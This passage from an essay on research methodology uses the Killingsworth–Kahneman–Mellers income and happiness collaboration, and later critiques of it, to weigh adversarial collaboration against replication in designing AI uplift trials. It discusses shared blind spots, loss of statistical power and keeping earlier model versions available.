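Instead, Killingsworth and Kahneman worked on the problem together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They accepted both results as valid and looked for a way to reconcile them. They suspected that the plateau applied only to unhappy people, and found this pattern in Killingsworth's own data. For people near the bottom 15% in happiness, the gain from a given proportional rise in income fell from 1.90 points below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which was not significantly different from zero. For people in the middle, happiness rose steadily at all incomes. Among the happiest 30%, it seemed to rise faster above $100,000.

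The team traced the conflict to the older survey's questions, which covered whether people had felt certain emotions during much of the previous day and allowed only yes or no answers. High earners' average score on the positive questions was 89% of the maximum. The questions could therefore separate unhappy people from the rest but could not distinguish degrees of happiness, so Kahneman and Deaton had measured unhappiness, although they described it as happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a dementia test that nearly every healthy person passes, which measures dementia well enough but can't show who is most intelligent.

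Killingsworth had also made an error by looking only at averages, which hid how the link with income differed between the top and bottom of the range. Both errors came from ordinary habits of data analysis, so a sympathetic colleague would have had little reason to question them.

The primary endpoint of Active Site's trial was similarly limited because it did not count partial progress. If skeptics treated it as a measure of everything AI adds, they would make an error much like Kahneman and Deaton's. The risk-concerned camp would quickly point this out, but would have the same difficulty noticing that an easy written test is weak evidence of practical skill.

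The case is imperfect evidence for adversarial collaboration. The team reanalysed existing data rather than designing a new study. Deaton took no part, and Killingsworth and colleagues say readers should not assume he agrees with their paper. They also admit they were lucky that the two data sets matched more closely than social scientists can normally expect.

### What rivals can miss together

In October 2024, about a year and a half after the income paper, outsiders published two critiques of it in the same journal. Each pointed to something that Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers had all accepted.

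Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, questioned the $100,000 threshold. The team had taken it from Kahneman and Deaton's study, adjusted it for inflation and split Killingsworth's data there without testing whether the data showed a threshold at that point. The split also allowed happiness to jump at $100,000, which made no sense as part of the explanation. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a straight line fit the data about as well as a bent one. If unhappy people's gains levelled off at all, they seemed to do so only after $200,000, where there were few people to study.

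In *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, Rohrer and Wenz (2024) objected to the claim that more money does little for unhappy people once they earn $100,000. The analysis compared different people at different incomes without adjusting for other differences between them. It also compared the least happy 15% at one income with the least happy 15% at another. Concluding that a pay rise would not help a particular unhappy person requires assuming that the person would stay among the least happy at each income as their own income rose. Rohrer and Wenz think this is implausible because money solves some people's problems and not others'. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers had noted that they were describing associations, but Rohrer and Wenz argue that such notes do little to stop readers drawing causal conclusions.

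Arslan calls the joint account "conciliatory". It let each man be right about his main finding, so neither had a strong reason to attack it. The two camps in the uplift dispute could be drawn to a similar settlement, such as agreeing that AI helps people with some training but not complete beginners. That may be true, but both camps would like it for reasons unrelated to the evidence, so they should have outsiders test it.

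Blohm and colleagues mention a related outcome, in which opponents discover a third view that they both reject. Common ground is usually useful, but it can also leave nobody on the team to defend an idea that deserves a hearing.

Rivals can also share a factual mistake. Every group of forecasters expected more novices to succeed in Active Site's trial than did. In the model's terms, the sharing rate for that assumption was close to 100%, so bringing in a rival would hardly have helped. A pilot would have been a better check. The organisers could even learn more from a friendly replication, because they now know how hard the tasks are and can change them.

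Compromise can weaken a design in two ways. The camps may choose a midpoint, such as two days of coaching when one side wanted none and the other wanted a week. The result might satisfy neither side, since skeptics could attribute any uplift to the coaching and concerned researchers could say there had been too little of it. Or the camps may give each side its own arm, which leaves fewer participants in each. If the novice trial's 153 people had been divided among four groups, the chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success between any two of them would have fallen from 73% to a little under half.

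Finally, a single jointly designed study can still mislead by chance. Both camps' endorsement does not make that less likely, but it may make readers trust the result more than they should. Others who repeated the 2001 study of the Linda problem got mixed results, which suggests that this risk is real.

### Combining joint design with a repeat

Psychologists have already combined the two methods. Lakens describes several projects in which the original authors, researchers who had come to doubt the finding, and many separate laboratories tested it together. The original authors approved the final design as the best available test of their prediction, so they could not easily blame the design if the prediction failed. The doubters were usually experts in the same field. The large number of participants made a chance result less likely, and the use of separate laboratories made it unlikely that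 one team's mistake would decide the outcome.

One project tested the claim that people respond faster when they move in the same direction as the action in a sentence they have just read. Lakens, who had cited the original study in his doctoral thesis, joined the project. The team, including the original authors, agreed beforehand that a difference under 50 milliseconds would be negligible and inconsistent with the theory. The new experiment tested 903 native English speakers and 375 others, compared with 44, 70 and 72 people in the original experiments. The typical effects were close to zero.

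Another tested "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Its laboratories used different combinations of procedures, so the conclusion did not depend on a single version of the task. The effect was 0.06 of the typical spread between individuals, with a 95% range from −0.02 to 0.14. The team had not fixed the smallest effect that would matter, but the range excludes the 0.3 that the team had used to represent the theory.

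Both projects found little or no effect, which was easier to agree on than a moderate effect would have been. They also relied on experiments that many universities could run cheaply, whereas no one could run an eight-week virology trial in 17 laboratories.

In a realistic version for uplift, the two camps would design one trial together, and a site that took no part in the negotiations would then repeat it. The second site could be friendly to either camp without much harm, because the rivals would already have challenged the design and the site's staff would only have to follow it. If the two checks work independently, then on the illustrative numbers used earlier, the combination would find about 42% of design errors and 68% of errors due to chance or execution. A friendly replication alone would find 10% and 60%, and a rival alone 35% and 20%.

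If a friendly replication comes before the adversarial collaboration, the organisers may pay for two trials with the same flaw. Replicating first makes sense only when both camps already accept the design and mainly suspect that the result was due to chance. The novice trial does not meet that condition, because critics dispute its participants, training and models.

A second trial would cost less than the first because the new site could reuse the protocol, teaching materials and analysis programs. But most of the novice trial's costs were fixed, and the new site would have to pay many of them again. If the camps can't afford this, they could repeat only the comparison that mattered most to their disagreement, such as coached participants against the control arm.

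Organisers of an uplift trial could also let outsiders do some of the checking at almost no expense. The neuroscience conference that Blohm and colleagues describe posts each team's proposal for open comment before its first workshop, so that other researchers can object or join. After the trial, the organisers could release records, without names, of each participant's group, attendance and success or failure at each task. These records are much less dangerous than transcripts of the models' output, and they would allow the kind of reanalysis that Arslan did for the income study. Arslan had only aggregated data and says the raw data could give a firmer answer.

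AI systems also change between uplift trials, a problem psychologists rarely face when they repeat a study. If the first site finds no uplift and the second finds a lot a year later with newer models, nobody can tell whether the first result was due to chance or the models improved. The second site should test the original models alongside the current ones. Before the first trial starts, the developers would have to agree to keep the old versions available until the second site has finished.
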